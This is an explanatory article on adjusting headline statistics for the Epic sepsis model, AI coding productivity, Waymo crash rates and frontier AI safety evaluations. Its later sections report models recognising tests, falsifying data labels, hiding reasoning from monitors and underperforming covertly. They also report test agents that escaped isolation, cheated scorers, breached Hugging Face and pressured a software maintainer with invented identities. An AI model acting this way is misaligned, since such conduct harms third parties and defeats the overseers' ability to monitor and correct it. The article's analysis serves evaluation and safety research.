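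Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team led by Andrew Wong published an outside test in 2021, and other teams followed. The model did worse in these tests than in Epic's own. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study at two Houston hospitals, cites earlier results for admitted patients in which the model, at standard alert thresholds, detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

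*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. An alert at that point looks like a success in the data but gives the doctor little new information. Epic had also checked the predictions against labels that weren't based on clinical criteria. In addition, the model didn't transfer well between hospitals.

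Epic released a second version in 2022 to address these problems, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ROC curve plots the share of sepsis cases the model catches (its sensitivity) against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every alert threshold.

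Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 of its model, from three sites of its own. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, so Epic's figures needed almost no derating. Version 1 had scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems, and a correction based on that poor record would have been far too harsh for version 2.

### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

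The AUROC covers all thresholds at once and doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. A hospital has to choose one threshold, and its staff have to deal with the false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
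| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet its alarms were right less often there than in Oregon, because far fewer of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis. The share of flagged patients who have the disease is

s × π / [s × π + f × (1 − π)]

where s is the sensitivity, f the share of other patients wrongly flagged and π the share of patients with the disease. In Oregon s was 0.60, f was 0.12 and π was 0.064, which gives about 25%. If the model ranked patients equally well at a hospital where only 1.8% had sepsis, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but just 8% of flagged patients would have the disease.

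Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there.

Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour until a count is available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

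The model rescored every patient every 15 minutes, while the AUROCs in the table treat a whole hospital visit as one prediction. For predicting sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another outside test of version 2, found a larger drop, from 0.86 per hospital stay to 0.62 per prediction. The per-stay figure is right for a ward that keeps a watchlist, but a nurse who has to answer each alert needs the per-prediction figure.

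Doctors saw the alerts, and their responses could affect the results. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders made the case more likely to count as sepsis. Early treatment may also have prevented the organ damage, making a correct warning look false. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to version 2, so a large distortion is unlikely. But the comparison may slightly favour version 2, because version 1 ran in the background during the study and couldn't influence the doctors. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

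### Pull requests, code and releases

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

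Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the period. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase.

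Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

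Conditions at the company also favoured AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experienced developers on mature projects.

A manager who budgets from the 2.09 figure alone would miss the added work for reviewers and the spending on AI tools. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but defects can take longer to appear. Spending on one of the AI tools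 rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at more stages, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These are the estimated increases after developers adopted successive generations of AI tools:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
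| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

A company could truthfully report either that AI multiplied its developers' code seventeenfold or that it raised releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation for the gap that people still have to review, test and release the code, and this work hasn't sped up as much. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, extra code would add nothing without extra human work, so 0.25 means that AI can replace only a little of the human effort in the later stages.

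The two figures in the most quoted contrast, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, don't cover quite the same tools or people. The 180% includes agents that work on their own after a developer assigns them a task. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because they can't release software directly. Without these agents, the increase in commits is 140%. The release figure also excludes developers with no recent releases, because a percentage change needs a starting number above zero. Among adopters of Claude Code, the analysis of commits included 17,346 people and the analysis of releases included 2,800.

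The percentages are also averages over individuals. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. Less active developers gained more from AI in this study, so an employer's total output would likely rise by less than the average suggests.

The study did not assign AI at random. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. They ran the same analysis on non-AI tools and found very small effects, which makes it less likely that adopters were simply entering a busy period.

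More releases don't necessarily lead to more use. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of them in their first three months didn't. The right stage to measure depends on the decision. A company planning how many reviewers it needs should look at pull requests, and one forecasting sales should start from releases or use.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

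The hardest figure to get right in assessing driverless cars is the crash rate for human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, compared driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies with automated cars have had to report their crashes to the federal government since 2021, and until mid-2025 that included almost any physical contact. Human drivers often don't report even serious damage, and more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

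In the study, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At face value, Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often.

Teoh and colleagues read the description of each of the 372 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64. Counting only those 64 lowers Waymo's rate from above the human rate to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below it (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

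Another method is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Doubling the human rate would put it at 8.1 per million miles, just above Waymo's 7.4. That would be unfair to Waymo, because many of its 372 reports describe contacts so light that a human driver might never report them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type, and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles. Different methods agree, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, although the comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo supplies.

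The size of the gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human one depends on a judgement about which crashes to count. If only the 25 clear cases counted, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. But across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor to report, so some of those may belong in the count.

Teoh and colleagues also corrected for road type. They removed freeway miles and crashes from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made people look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo operates. The remaining roads still differ. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust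 for that because no one publishes mileage by speed limit.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no passenger to hurt, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean riders are 81% safer. The overall result also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

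No Waymo car had a fatal crash in the 50 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none a third of the time. By the rule of three, ruling out the human rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo announced its 200-millionth driverless mile in February 2026, so a newer study could provide stronger evidence.

### Missing denominators and changing models

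Cruise, another company with driverless cars, had 41 comparable crashes before it stopped operating the cars in 2023. Cruise's mileage isn't public, so its crash rate is unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that files reports. This method can show that an unusually high share of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, for example, but not that its crash rate is low.

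Taking a rate's numerator and denominator from different sources doesn't solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the miles that companies reported to California, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. This is close to the national rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the similarity means little because, according to the paper, the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults. Counting news reports of harm from chatbots presents the same difficulty, since only the developer knows how many conversations took place.

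The organisations with the most to gain or lose often hold the data. Epic gave Wong and colleagues its accuracy figures for version 2 in a video meeting. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers can't name their company or share its data. Demirer and colleagues relied partly on confidential usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Outsiders can't fully check these results, though they may well be right.

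It can also be hard to tell which version of a system a record describes. Anthropic released three new models while He and colleagues were following the company in their study. They tried to estimate the effect of each release and, as a check, of an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the record can't show whether better models or growing experience raised output. A hospital or company can avoid some of these problems by introducing a new version in some departments before others, ideally in random order, or by running it alongside the old one without using its output.

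### Revising a correction after release

Before a hospital switches on the sepsis model, it has to estimate how many alarms will be right. The results from the four health systems (13%, 26%, 25% and 20%) average 21%, and their standard deviation s is about 6 percentage points. How quickly the hospital's own records should replace this starting estimate p depends on that spread. In a standard Bayesian calculation, the starting estimate counts for as much as m flagged patients of the hospital's own, where

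m = p(1 − p) / s² − 1

With unrounded figures, m is about 46. Although the study covered more than 200,000 visits, its average is worth only 46 flagged patients at a fifth hospital, because the sites differed so much. If k of the hospital's first n flagged patients turn out to have sepsis, the revised estimate is

(m × p + k) / (m + n)

Suppose 39 of the first 300 patients do, or 13%. The revised estimate is 14%, so the hospital's own record already outweighs the published one. Four sites are too few to estimate m precisely, but any value near 46 would give almost the same answer after 300 patients.

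The calculation assumes that the same version of the model scored all 300 patients at the same threshold, and that the hospital defined sepsis as the study did. If any of these changes, the hospital should give the older records less weight or start again. A new version might be better, as Epic's second one was, but that is only a forecast until records come in.

Forecasters can also settle on a correction too early. Three months after adopting AI, developers in He and colleagues' month-by-month analysis produced about 1.5 times as much as they had before adoption, and after nine months they produced twice as much. A company that based its final forecast on the first three months would have set it too low.

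Dividing the observed failure rate, or its upper bound, by the share of failures that are recorded corrects for missing reports, just as it does for a scorer that overlooks harmful answers. If users report one harmful answer in ten, a million answers with no reports give an upper confidence bound of 30 harmful answers per million, rather than 3. The reporting rate is hard to estimate, and the best way is to check a random sample of cases that nobody reported.

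Until someone has done that, bad news from monitoring should count for more than good news. A cluster of confirmed failures is enough to lower a claim of protection at once, while a quiet month may only mean that people stopped reporting. For estimates of dangerous capability, the absence of known misuse is even weaker evidence, because criminals hide what they do and safeguards may have stopped their attempts.

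## Safety claims under attack, under observation and in real incidents

A lack of incidents in monitoring records is weak evidence of safety, so developers also test their safeguards and their models' behaviour. They publish figures such as "refuses 99% of harmful requests" or "misbehaved in 0.2% of runs". These figures are hard to apply to real use, because attackers change tactics after a refusal and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

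### Fixed requests and attackers who adapt

A block rate on a fixed set of requests measures how a system handles known attacks. The developer can train against those attacks, or others like them, and the score may then improve more than the system's actual protection. A real attacker can see what the system refuses and keep trying requests outside the set until one works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both fixed and adaptive tests. For the fixed test, OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to draw harmful answers from its earlier models. Astra refused more of these than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI notes that older models were bound to score lower on prompts aimed at them, so the gap probably overstates the improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps to show that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one style of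 attack. But that attacker also targeted older models, so the comparison with Sol is still unfair.

OpenAI reports that Astra again did better than earlier models in the adaptive test, where one harmful answer in n attempts counts as a failure. Both tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, so the complete system should be harder to attack successfully than the model alone.

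How well a system is protected can depend heavily on how many times an attacker tries. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or document try to redirect an agent. In its internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If each attempt independently failed at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 330 tries. An attacker who learns from each failure might need fewer. If Astra's failures are concentrated in a few situations, most attackers would need many more tries, though a few would need hardly any.

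An outside test showed a smaller improvement than OpenAI's internal test, in which the failure rate fell 18-fold. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, a threefold improvement. Counting success over 15 attempts explains little of the difference between the tests, because the improvement per attempt would still be only about 3.5-fold if the attempts were independent. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the internal test. Gray Swan's figure is the better starting point for an agent that will face attackers with their own methods.

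### What a claim of protection should state

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably also which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. They should then list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI considers it important for third parties to gather or assess the evidence.

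The list of safeguards should include more than refusals. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. A block rate measures only some of the system safeguards.

A useful claim would state the testers' skill, the effort they were allowed, the time they needed for their first success, and how quickly the developer finds and fixes such failures. Here is an invented example: "Five experienced testers without access to the model's weights needed 40 working hours in total to get a seriously harmful answer, and we fixed the weakness two days later." A reader can compare that with the attackers they expect. The time to first failure shouldn't be read as how long the public product will withstand attack, because a thousand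 equally skilled people working separately would together put in 40 hours in under three minutes.

The speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of the attack. Suppose attackers need T_find days on average to find a new way past the safeguards, the developer needs T_fix days to notice and close it, and the search then starts again. The share of time during which the safeguards are open is

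T_fix / (T_find + T_fix)

If attackers need 30 days to break the safeguards and the repair takes 3, the system is exposed 9% of the time. Exposure is also 9% if the safeguards last 10 days and the repair takes one, but it rises to half if both take 30 days. This calculation allows for only one weakness at a time, so real exposure could be higher. It is also the wrong measure when a single successful attack is enough to cause a disaster, because the time to the first failure then matters most.

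### Models that recognise a test

Developers also publish figures for how often a model misbehaves when no one is attacking it, for instance by deceiving its user or ignoring a restriction. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make these figures too low. Testers often look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

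Apollo also tested Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends).

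A short calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Let a be the share of runs that the model recognises as tests, and assume that it never misbehaves in those. All the observed misbehaviour then comes from the remaining runs, so

rate when unaware = observed rate / (1 − a)

For Astra's 0.17% this gives:

| Share of runs recognised as tests | Rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% |
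| 50% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |

A model can recognise a test without saying so. The correction would be about a factor of two if the model recognised only the tests it mentioned. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the test records, depending on the test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In one group of tests for covert misbehaviour, the copies identified practically every record as a test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning had mentioned a test in 26.8% of them.

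The 17% in the last row is not a forecast, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during a task. The table shows that a low observed rate means little until testers have some idea of *a*. Awareness can also raise the observed rate, since, as OpenAI points out, a model may act carelessly because it believes that nothing in its surroundings is real.

### Replaying real conversations

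One remedy is to test a model on conversations that don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. A second model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the released model would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify the replayed conversations, it labelled 5.1% of them as tests, nearly the same share as for real ones.

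OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with what happened after release, which developers can seldom do with a safety test. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

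A simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replays. The replays were better mainly for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, where they were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be, so a developer would do well to publish both forecasts and investigate where they disagree.

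Replays also can't detect rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure just below that limit could still happen about five times a day in a service with a million daily messages. The replayed conversations also come from users of an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for riskier things. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

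The study's conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat it on the same data. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, the public collection of older conversations that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This makes WildChat useful for independently checking a developer's claim, but not for setting an exact rate.

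To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. It couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model imitated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, which is 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (approximate 95% interval 30% to 69%). Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, which would mean more than 600 flags a day for a service with a million daily tasks.

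The Codex replays were less convincing than the chats. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's lower rate, but Astra may also have recognized tests without mentioning them. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

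### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's monitor found those 34 and 73 cases partly by reading each model's chain of thought, so a model whose reasoning reveals less will be flagged less often even if it behaves no better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

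The two models would be equally badly behaved if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were 34/73, or 47%, of its rate for Sol. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, for example, it would be catching only 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI found that a monitor can usually recognise those from the actions alone. It is more plausible for deception, or for deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake.

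Most of the evidence for reduced monitorability comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should still leave evidence in what it writes. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

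The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it "would likely be unable to catch" Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks. His worry concerns the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors are worst at detecting, though it isn't a measurement. A claim that rests on monitoring should therefore give the monitor's detection rate for the model in question. The developer also has to remeasure that rate for every new model, since a rate measured on Sol would have been too high for Astra.

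### Two breaches during testing

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. They got round both restrictions through a shared service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capability.

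Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that every important removal is noted in the text.

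The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board. The staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. A test of the monitoring tool that counted alerts would have scored this as a success, but the assumption that people would understand what an alert meant and act on it failed.

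AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in its own testing, in which seven models attempted a security challenge over 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

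This time the isolation between the agents and AISI's other systems held. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable.

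A simple product shows why no score for the model would have covered these failures:

chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that the surroundings let it succeed

Behaviour tests estimate the first factor. OpenAI's staff had assumed that isolation kept the second close to zero. The two factors also aren't independent, because a persistent agent keeps looking for a gap, and the agents at OpenAI told one another what they found. A test of a single agent would have missed that communication.

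Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety is a property of the whole deployment, including the permissions, the monitoring and the people who can intervene, not only of the model. The paper proposes a framework and presents no new data, but both incidents fit it well. A developer that quotes a low misbehaviour rate should therefore list the deployment conditions that the rate depends on and test each one separately.

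### From an incident to a rate

A confirmed incident proves that a failure is possible. It refutes any claim that agents *cannot* leave their isolated environment or *would not* deceive a stranger to finish a task. It provides very little evidence of how often such failures happen.

In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that attacked depends heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. But of the agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Because the agents recruited one another, the attack is statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones, and neither figure can be used as a rate elsewhere.

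AISI observed the behaviour in 10 of 122 runs (8%), and the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 14%. The formula assumes independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and one involved Sol, which made 35. Even this difference between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs influenced one another.

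To measure a rate, testers must recreate the conditions and run them many times. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the gains are largest in tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident and only two- to threefold in realistic work. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In simulated office work, harmful outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0% when the models had the default instructions about asking for approval. Without those instructions, they fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% to 3.4%.

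OpenAI says that it did not train Astra specifically for the shortcut test, and that a rate of zero there does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. A test by AISI, included in OpenAI's system card, supports this. AISI simulated a hard security challenge in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

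For anyone planning to give Astra a hard security task without mentioning the internet, 12% is a better starting estimate than the zero in OpenAI's test. Clearer instructions are an easy improvement, but two failures in 500 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%.

Both of AISI's figures come from a simulation, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in one. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, 12% is too high for real systems. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models described parts of their real surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their limits. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much such beliefs affect Astra's behavior.

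## Putting the corrections into a safety case

Each correction so far changes a single figure. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to connect many such figures to a conclusion about harm. A safety case is a written argument for that connection, which others can check. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, ties the case to "a given operating environment", so a figure that holds only under test conditions can't support it without correction.

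### The inability template for cyber risk

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at Windscale, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, recount. AI developers had no ready-made version of the method. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for a single argument, that a model isn't capable enough to add unacceptably to cyber risk. Four of the seven authors worked at AISI, which published the template with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The argument runs in five steps:

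1. **Top claim.** Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer tests for known kinds of attack and monitors for new kinds after release.
2. **Risk models.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, the model helps a person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
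3. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test a model on real infrastructure, so testers use practice exercises in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. They measure how well non-experts and apprentices do, and the apprentices' level becomes the threshold.
4. **Results.** The model stays below the threshold in every set-up that matters, for instance when it works alone as an agent and when it assists a person.
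5. **Elicitation.** The results reflect what the model can do, not merely what the testers managed to get out of it.

Each step needs its own justification, and the template records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. One defeater is that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Another weak point is that step 2 lets developers test only the easiest risk models, assuming that a model that can't help with simple attacks can't help with difficult ones. AI models have uneven skills, so one could fail an exercise that people find easy and still be useful for a harder attack.

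If step 5 fails, the whole argument fails. Suppose apprentices solve 60% of the exercises and the model solves 30%, but the model would solve 65% with better prompts and a larger budget. The top claim then loses its support, even though the developer reported the 30% accurately. Goemans and colleagues divide the causes of such an underestimate into ordinary under-elicitation, where testers don't try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. They assume there are no other important causes.

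AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as a good argument for models of low enough capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but doesn't claim that the argument would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

### Setting the upward correction

An assessor who wants to correct the 30% should start from the risk model, because it determines whose efforts the test has to match. For an unskilled attacker, modest elicitation may be enough. For a skilled one, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, build a harness around it and train it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). The testers then revise all of this on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more failures with trivial causes and extra effort brings little gain.

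Testers should try everything that the attacker in the safety case could already do, because they don't need to estimate a gain they have measured. The gain from a larger budget is the easiest to measure. In AISI's experiments, raising the token cap alone made cyber time horizons seven times longer but gave almost no gain on medical conversations, so assessors shouldn't apply a correction measured on one kind of task to another.

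The remaining quantity to estimate is progress after release. One way is to test a similar model from a year ago with today's best prompts and harness, and compare the result with its score at release. The difference shows how much a year of outside work added. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for improvements that other people achieve with similar models. Neither method reveals improvements that attackers keep to themselves. For example, a government might train a model on its own secret collection of software vulnerabilities.

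The correction also needs an end date. A developer that hosts a model can test it again in six months and withdraw it if necessary, so the correction has to cover only those six months. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so the correction for an open model has to cover years of improvements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for companies that build on someone else's model. The supplier may update the model without notice, and the company's safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

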